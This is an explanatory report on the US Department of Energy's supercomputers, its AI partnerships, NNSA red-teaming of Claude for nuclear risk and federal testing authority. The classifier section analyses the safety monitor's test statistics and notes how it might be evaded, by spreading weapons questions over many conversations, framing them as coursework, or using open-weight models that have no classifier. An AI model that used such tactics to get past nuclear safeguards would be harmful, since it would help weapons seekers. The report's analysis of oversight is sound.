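# The US Department of Energy, its national laboratories and frontier AI

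## What does the Department of Energy bring to frontier AI?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds energy research, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees 17 national laboratories. It has classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, a large store of scientific data, and several of the fastest scientific computers in the world. It has not built a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have.

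The Department of Energy holds nuclear secrets because it inherited the work of the Manhattan Project, the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos and other sites during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress moved that work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled both weapons and reactors, and in 1977 it merged the commission's successor into the new Department. In 1999, after a spying scandal at Los Alamos, Congress put the weapons work under a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA maintains the warheads and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its three laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Most of the Department's other 14 laboratories do open science or energy research.

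The computers have the same origin. The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in 1992. Since then, weapons scientists have had to assess ageing warheads using smaller experiments and simulations, and the simulations need very large computers. The open-science laboratories bought similar ones to study fusion, materials and the climate.

At all but one of the laboratories, the government owns the site and sets the mission, while a contractor employs the staff. For example, UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research nonprofit Battelle, manages Oak Ridge, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). Most laboratory scientists are therefore not civil servants, and a laboratory can negotiate its own research agreement with a company, subject to the Department's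 approval.

### The machines

The Department has three exascale computers: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Livermore. Each can do more than a billion billion arithmetic operations per second (one exaflop). Outside scientists compete for time on Frontier and Aurora. El Capitan belongs to the NNSA and mainly simulates nuclear weapons. It led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, until June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, overtook it. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the three American machines hold second, third and fourth place in the November 2026 list.

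Two smaller machines matter for AI. Thousands of university and laboratory researchers have used Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley, since 2021. Los Alamos uses Venado for national security work and for combining simulation with AI. In 2025, the Department and its partners announced a newer group of machines geared much more towards AI.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Size | Status in December 2026 |
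|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | 1.353 exaflops, double precision | Running since 2022 |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel Max | 1.012 exaflops, double precision | Running; passed one exaflop in 2024 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | AMD MI300A | 1.809 exaflops, double precision | Running since 2024 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Grace Hopper | About 2,500 Grace Hopper chips | Running since 2024 |
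| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | NVIDIA A100 | About 0.08 exaflops, double precision | Running, with an extension planned |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | More than 4,000 chips | Running since autumn 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA Blackwell | 10,000 chips | Due in 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | At least ten times Perlmutter's scientific output, as planned | Due in late 2026; opening unconfirmed |
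| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | "Far exceeding Frontier" | Due in 2028 |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA Blackwell | 100,000 chips | No completion date announced |

The NNSA plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Berkeley will run an early-access system named Cech ahead of Doudna.

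### Why the speeds do not compare

The table mixes chip counts with exaflops because the published speeds measure different things. A simulation of a warhead or a fusion plasma advances in millions of small steps, and a rounding error in one step carries into the next. Physicists therefore use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, or about 16 significant digits. Neural networks can use 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number (4 bits allow only 16 distinct values) and lose little accuracy. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so the same chip can process many more of them each second.

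The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility rates the Lux machine at 0.317 exaflops in double precision, 20 exaflops in the 8-bit format for training AI and 40 exaflops in the 4-bit format for running it. The 4-bit rating is about 126 times the double-precision one.

Those three figures also aren't directly comparable with TOP500 results, because they are theoretical peaks, while the TOP500 measures how fast a machine solves a very large system of linear equations. On that test Lux reached 0.221 exaflops in November 2026, about 70% of its peak, and ranked 14th. A separate benchmark lets a machine do most of the same calculation in lower precision and then correct the answer. According to DataCentreNews UK, Frontier reaches 11.4 exaflops on that benchmark and 1.353 on the TOP500 test.

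The 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" that NVIDIA advertises for Solstice and Equinox together therefore does not mean that the new machines are a thousand times faster than El Capitan, which is rated at 1.809 exaflops. The same caution applies to the Department's claim of more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops) across its supercomputers, which appears in Idaho National Laboratory slides with a footnote about low precision. Solstice and Equinox alone would make up more than half of that total, so it almost certainly includes machines that do not yet exist.

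### How long a frontier training run would take

NVIDIA's figure does allow a rough estimate of what Solstice could do for AI. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the amount of computing above which California's law on frontier AI begins to apply to a model. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer* gives the 2,200 exaflops as NVIDIA's combined rating for the two machines. Spread evenly over 110,000 chips, that is 20 petaflops (0.02 exaflops) per chip, and Solstice's share is 2,000 exaflops, or 2 × 10^21 operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another. If Solstice achieved 40% of its rated speed, it would perform 8 × 10^20 operations per second, and

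10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^20) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

This is too optimistic, because twenty petaflops matches NVIDIA's rating for a Blackwell chip in 4-bit arithmetic with "sparsity", a method that doubles the nominal speed by skipping zeros. Developers have mostly trained large models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats without sparsity. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chip's rating is an eighth as high, and the run takes 11 to 12 days. Lux, at its 8-bit rating and the same 40%, would need about 145 days.

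Solstice would therefore be a powerful machine for training, though much smaller than the largest that companies have planned. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would install about 400,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, four times the number in Solstice, at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI to use. Those chips are also of the Blackwell generation, and the campus was due to be fully operational by mid-2026.

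Comparing electric power avoids the question of numerical precision. According to the Idaho slides, all the Department's supercomputers total about 230 megawatts, while the plan for Abilene was 1,200. The research group Epoch AI estimates that companies and governments worldwide have deployed the equivalent of more than 15 million NVIDIA H100 chips, a figure that 翁 (2026) repeats in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so all of Solstice would be less than 2% of that total. No leading developer needs the Department's chips to train its next model. In the partnerships that followed, companies have mostly provided computing to the laboratories.

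### Who pays for the new machines, and who uses them

Laboratories used to buy a supercomputer through a competition that took years, and then own all of it. Discovery follows that pattern. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers, to Accelerate American* (2025) sets out a different model for Lux, in which the Department and the chip maker AMD both invest in the machine and both use it. The Department put the combined public and private funding for Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion, but did not break it down by machine or investor.

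Oak Ridge operates Lux, which offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server holding eight of the AI chips). Half of the time goes to the Genesis Mission, the Department's AI-for-science programme. The other half is for paying users, public or private, who may keep their results proprietary. AMD uses some of that half for its own development and testing and can bring in partners. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours per six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously for that period. One early customer is Arena Physica, a private company that plans to train its next model of electromagnetic fields on Lux with AMD, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). Oak Ridge advertises Lux as an "SI" machine, for Super Intelligence, which is the Department's recent name for AI in general and doesn't imply superhuman ability.

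The Department's main argument for sharing machines in this way is speed. In October 2025 it promised Lux for early 2026. Builders were still at work in July, with the first projects due in October, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux becomes the first Genesis Mission supercomputer with Discovery to follow*, and the machine entered the TOP500 in mid-November. Lux was more than half a year late, but it took only about 13 months from the announcement, while Discovery will take more than two years. Some of that difference is due to the chips, since AMD was already selling those for Lux while those for Discovery were still in development.

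Much less is public about the two Argonne machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle to Build Largest* (2025) describes "shared investments and shared computing power" with NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle. The Department would get immediate access to Oracle's existing AI computers, followed by Equinox and then Solstice. The announcement doesn't specify how the partners will divide the cost or the computing time. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice, where it will be built and exactly what research it is for. The Department still listed Solstice in a timeline of announced systems in March 2026, but until someone publishes a contract or a site, the 100,000 chips are better treated as a plan than as capacity the Department has.

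The Department also has land, and in 2025 it invited companies to build private AI data centres there, with their own power plants. That July it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It hoped to have data centres operating by the end of 2027. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Department's general page about AI, was last revised in May 2026 and still presents the scheme as an announced plan, listing no finished project.

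### Company models inside the laboratories

The laboratories received companies' models before most of the new hardware. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install on Venado one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers from all three NNSA laboratories were to share the model. OpenAI listed nuclear security, cybersecurity, energy and basic science among the intended uses. Because the model runs on Los Alamos's own computer, staff questions can stay on the laboratory's network.

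In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was opening Claude for Enterprise, the business version of its model, to about 10,000 scientists and other staff. They would use it for routine work and for research, including analysing data and developing hypotheses. Early in 2026 the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In mid-2026 the Department of Energy listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among its Genesis Mission partners, but not Anthropic.

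It is hard to judge what staff have gained from these models. The accounts of both deployments come largely from the companies that supplied the models, and they describe the deployments' purposes but include no measured results.

The Department wants the partnerships for the companies' money and chips, and for models it could not build itself. Jacob Wentz makes a scientific case for them in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that developers are running short of good training data. The laboratories hold decades of experimental records, many of them too disorganized to use, and their supercomputers can generate data that exist nowhere else, such as data on nuclear reactions or how materials decay. A model trained on such data could help design the next simulation,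 whose results would then train the next model.

Wentz supports the partnerships but thinks they give spies more targets. Classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research is not, so an intruder trying to steal a company's model might also obtain information about nuclear work. The government might also mistake commercial theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more harshly than it otherwise would. As more partners share data, it also becomes easier for spies to bypass the laboratories. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. He wants strict identity checks for anyone who uses laboratory data, and he wants the most sensitive material kept inside the laboratories.

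Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive national security data at all. She was speaking to *Wired* in October 2025 about Anthropic's work with the NNSA. Better protection against theft, which is Wentz's concern, would not resolve her objection.

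How far her worry applies depends on the arrangement. A model installed on a laboratory's closed network need not send anything back to its maker. Lux runs under the Department's "moderate" security controls, which allow export-controlled data but not yet data covered by the stricter arms-trade rules, so it cannot be used for classified weapons data. The hardest case is the American Science Cloud, which the Department plans to use to share data, models and computing among laboratories, universities and companies. In March 2026, four months after the Genesis Mission began, the Department reported that an expert group was still working on the cloud's plan for cybersecurity and vetting users.

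## How does the Department test AI models for nuclear risk?

The Department tests models for nuclear risk through the NNSA, whose testers question a company's model in a secure environment, judge the answers using classified knowledge, and tell the company in general terms how the model did. Most of what is public about this testing concerns Anthropic's model Claude. The work on Claude began in 2024 and led to a filter that checks users' conversations for weapons questions. In February 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the administration put the work in doubt.

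### Why a company cannot judge the risk alone

A developer can hire virologists to grade a model's answers and find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The people best qualified to grade answers about nuclear weapons hold security clearances and cannot discuss the details with anyone who doesn't. Without their help, a company cannot write questions about weapon design steps it has never heard of, or tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. A cleared expert cannot just grade the answers for the company either, because confirming that an answer is right could reveal a secret.

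OpenAI had only public information when it tested its o1 model for nuclear risk. It asked the model 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reactor physics, enrichment and the theft of nuclear material, and 87 more that required expert knowledge and calculation. On the larger set, the finished model beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by 20%. In o1's 2024 system card, a document describing the model and its tests, OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department's help.

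### From red teaming to a classifier

NNSA staff began red teaming Claude in April 2024, which means they tried to make it produce harmful output. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and believed that nobody had run a frontier model in a top secret environment before. The secure setting protects the questions as well as the answers, because the weapons experts' questions would show an adversary which problems matter. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

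The pilot had already begun when President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 called for AI testing in classified settings. Wendin Smith, who led the NNSA's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" for such evaluations.

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard, a process Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into concerning and benign.

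Testing the classifier required prompts with known labels. The NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

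This limits the access that worried Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. The NNSA passed nuclear knowledge to a private company, but only in a form it had cleared for sharing.

### What the test scores show

In the test that Anthropic reported, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missing about one in 19, and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

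Anthropic gave no breakdown of harmful and benign prompts, but its figures imply one. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the harmful share of the test set,

0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73.

The set of 300 prompts contained roughly 219 harmful ones (about 73%) and only about 80 benign ones. The classifier missed 11 of the harmful prompts.

Eighty benign conversations are a small sample from which to conclude that a classifier raises no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of such conversations would still have about a 5% chance (0.963^80) of making no errors in 80 tries. With 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out a false-positive rate above about 3.7%, but it cannot distinguish between rates of 3%, 1% and zero.

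The difference matters because harmful conversations are rare. If 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 37,000 innocent conversations, nearly 400 for every real attempt it caught. Even at 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000, or more than ten for every real attempt caught. To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false positive. Its suggestion that the classifier would leave legitimate research and teaching alone therefore went further than the test could support.

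Chance affects the detection rate less. With about 219 harmful prompts, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 91% to 97%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the prompts resemble what a real adversary would write. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, and the classifier was based on the same agency's list of indicators. Someone hiding a weapons project might spread the questions over many conversations or present them as coursework, so the 94.8% is best read as the detection rate for fairly plain requests. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing and did not say whether the final scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used for tuning.

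### False alarms in real conversations

By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. Real conversations were messier than the artificial ones. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

Anthropic caught these errors with a method it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about a bombed enrichment plant may look worrying alone, but many similar questions in the same week suggest that people are asking about a news story. With that context, the second step correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

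A second step of this kind is sensible when real attempts are rare, because some false alarms from the classifier are then acceptable. But it could also miss a real attempt made during a surge of news, which might look like another question about current events. Anthropic has not published how often either kind of error happens in real traffic.

As evidence that the classifier works in practice, Anthropic reported that it had flagged prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but the red teamers used deliberately concerning prompts, so it provides little evidence about whether the classifier catches disguised ones.

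Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt the tool. The forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream now aims to develop common threat models, tests and safeguards. However, a classifier of this kind protects only models that a company runs on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without a classifier.

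### Do chatbots add to the danger?

The main reason to doubt that AI models add much to nuclear risk is that information has long been the easier part of making a bomb. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts reportedly thought would work. But they had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either usually takes a large industrial effort, and a chatbot cannot supply them. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

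That argument is weakened by the fact that the Livermore physicists had doctorates and years to do the work. A model that could stand in for scarce experts might shorten the work, particularly for a government that already had the nuclear material but lacked experienced designers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary of preliminary research with nuclear security experts, concentrates on civilian materials and facilities. It raises the possibility that AI could help people overcome the physical, technical and logistical barriers to acquiring nuclear material or sabotaging a plant. If so, a test that covers only weapon design would miss part of the risk.

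If a model produces a correct piece of classified design information, the NNSA will recognise it. If it doesn't, the model may not contain the information, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Even a model that contains a lot of nuclear information may add little to what a person could find in a library. Measuring how much the model helps requires a trial comparing people who have it with people who don't.

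Anthropic has run trials like that for biology. In one, reported in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, participants who used the model did about twice as well as those without it, although experts did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed. In the card's one-paragraph nuclear section, Anthropic said that it runs no nuclear tests of its own and relies on the NNSA, in a formal partnership that began in February 2024. Anthropic does not publish the NNSA's results. The agency gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic does not see the full evidence either.

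OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile given nuclear risk a lower priority in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from the risk categories it formally tracks to those it was still researching. Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous capabilities used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Version 3 of its safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

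Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers four priority risks, none of them nuclear, and gives the criteria behind that choice. The company looked for threats that combined high potential damage with high likelihood, gave AI a clear role beyond that of existing technology, and were plausible in light of history. Nuclear terrorism probably does badly on the last two. A separate framework, which Anthropic published to comply with California law, still describes how the company assesses and reduces nuclear threats.

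The public evidence therefore gives little reason to think that today's chatbots enable people to build a bomb who could not otherwise do so. But the NNSA holds the most relevant results, so the public has to take its judgement largely on trust. While that remains so, a classifier is an easy precaution, particularly as models are improving quickly at physics and engineering.

### The break with Anthropic

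In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the two sides also argued about nuclear war, specifically whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States.

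On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out. Salem describes the phase-out as open to agencies in general, while Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, describes it as meant for military users. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Buntz found that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using Claude even for routine work such as summarising papers.

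An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not mention the nuclear tests. Read literally, the president's order would stop them, because NNSA staff have to run Claude in order to red team it. Anthropic can keep using the classifier without the government, because it runs on the company's own systems. But Anthropic would lose the NNSA's help in updating the indicators and checking new versions, and the classifier would probably become less reliable as models and users' methods changed.

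On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Croxton (2026) also reported the defeat in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The label is separate from the president's instruction to civilian agencies, so the ruling does not by itself settle what the Department of Energy may do.

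It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the partnership as continuing, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no nuclear section. The July card follows Anthropic's new safety policy in assessing only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced that policy three days before the president's order, so the nuclear section could be missing even if the NNSA still tests Claude.

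After the dispute, the Department could still test other developers' models. It also contributes nuclear expertise to the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency testing group that the Commerce Department convenes.

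## What authority does the Department have over AI developers?

The Department of Energy has no general power to make an AI company submit a model for testing or to delay its release. It can test a model when the developer agrees, and presidents have told it to develop the ability to do so. Only one of the main bills in Congress to impose federal evaluation on developers would put the Department in charge.

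The Department comes closest to direct authority over AI developers in its control of nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it, no matter who produces it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. In principle, a weapon design that a chatbot worked out would fall under the same rule. But the act has no provisions on software testing, and using it against an AI company would probably raise the same free-speech objections as in 1979.

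### Presidential instructions since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave the Department 270 days to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's output could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. Biden also told the Department to develop guardrails against those threats.

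The order required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety test results to the government, but the Commerce Department administered this requirement. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The reports were due to start in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

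Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was more specific about nuclear risk. It made the Department, through the NNSA, responsible for testing models' "capacity to generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks", as quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. The Department had 120 days, until late February 2025, to develop the ability to test models rapidly. It had to begin evaluating frontier models within 180 days and finish each model's first evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model. It also had to report to the president within 270 days, and every year after that, on its findings and whether anything needed correcting.

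All three deadlines fell after Biden had left office. The memorandum also bound only the Department. Developers chose whether to make their models available, and the 30-day period began when they did.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that had nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber expertise. The Department of Energy would recruit AI researchers and, alongside the National Science Foundation, invest in testbeds. The plan was a policy statement and created no new legal powers.

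On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The published text of the new memorandum contains no requirement to test models for nuclear risk. The Department must help plan secure computing facilities, including a test range for national security uses of AI. It must share data and models with the military and the intelligence agencies, and apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission. Together with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, it must also form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology, for example from rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers. Those partnerships may include joint red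 teaming. The Pentagon, through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence are responsible for writing standard test methods for national security AI. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September, which could contain a nuclear testing requirement.

A provision relevant to the dispute with Anthropic requires agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". Even if the Department found that Anthropic had repeatedly acted against the policies, it could use such an exception to continue the nuclear tests of Claude.

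### Joining the Commerce Department's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do separately from how reliably it refuses.

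The Department of Energy is a member of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and chairs. The founding members in November 2024 were the Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members jointly design evaluations and carry out red teaming on subjects including nuclear and biological weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

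Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests, and the tests may take place in classified environments. NNSA staff can therefore ask a Google or xAI model questions that they could never send to those companies. But their access depends on CAISI's agreements. If a developer withdrew, the Department could not insist on continuing unless it had its own agreement with the company, as the NNSA had with Anthropic. NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations covered nuclear risk or involved the Department's staff.

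The taskforce's official standing has also weakened. In 2024, NIST described it as a way of carrying out Biden's memorandum, which Trump has since rescinded. Agencies can cooperate without it, but a future CAISI director would find it easier to let the group lapse.

### The NSA's lead on cyber tests

Three days before the new memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA design the process, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

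The section on testing does not name the Department of Energy. It tells the lead agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they could bring in the laboratories' computer scientists but don't have to. The order defines a covered model by its cyber abilities alone. A model with dangerous knowledge of warheads but little hacking ability would not qualify, although the most capable models tend to be good at both.

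The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Outsiders cannot easily check for such gaps. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration had finalised the framework by early August. The administration had still not published the text by mid-October.

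Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is a licensing system in practice. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That compulsion came from the Commerce Department, which administers the export rules. The Department of Energy has no comparable power over commercial AI.

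The Department also has no place in the leadership of the newest White House body, the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads it. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) names three co-leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House.

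### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

One bill would give the Department compulsory powers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would require the secretary of energy to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days, and would require every developer of an "advanced" AI system to take part.

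A system counts as advanced if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This makes the threshold hard to adjust, which is a weakness because better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. A dangerous model could fall below the threshold before Congress approved a new one.

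On request, a developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights (the trained parameters) and design details. CAISI cannot require this under its voluntary agreements. Collecting this material would also create a new target for attackers. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk even for the milder June 2026 order, because federal systems would hold sensitive details of many companies' models. A store of weights would be far more valuable to a thief than those details.

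Under the bill, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying. Deployment includes selling access and releasing the weights openly, but not a company's use of the model on its own premises. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

To comply with the ban, a developer must join the programme and supply what the secretary asks for, but the text doesn't require the model to pass any test. The Department would give the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could still legally release the model. The bill would mainly serve to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering standards, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware, and then update it every year. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including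 potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it has not become law. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Hazard levels modelled on nuclear sites

A more recent proposal borrows the Department's methods but gives it a smaller role. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, dated November 2026 with no named author, calls for a common scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies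 would check the safeguards while models were in development. The proposal does not specify which agency would employ them.

One model for the scale is the Department's classification of its own nuclear facilities. Category 1 covers facilities where an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site boundary, Category 2 those where such consequences would stay within the site, and Category 3 those where they would stay close to the accident. Staff begin by comparing the amount of each radioactive material in a building with published thresholds. The more hazardous categories require a more demanding safety analysis.

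One advantage for AI is that a public rule would determine the safeguards, whereas today each company writes its own. However, the danger is harder to measure in AI. A safety engineer can weigh the plutonium in a building and calculate how far a release would spread, but an AI model has no equivalent quantity. Training compute is easy to count but is only a rough guide to danger, and capability tests can miss abilities that the testers fail to draw out. The proposal would check its levels against real incidents, which would help with cyberattacks because there are many of them. No chatbot is known to have helped someone build a nuclear weapon, so the nuclear levels would rest on expert judgement.

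### Energy, Commerce or someone else?

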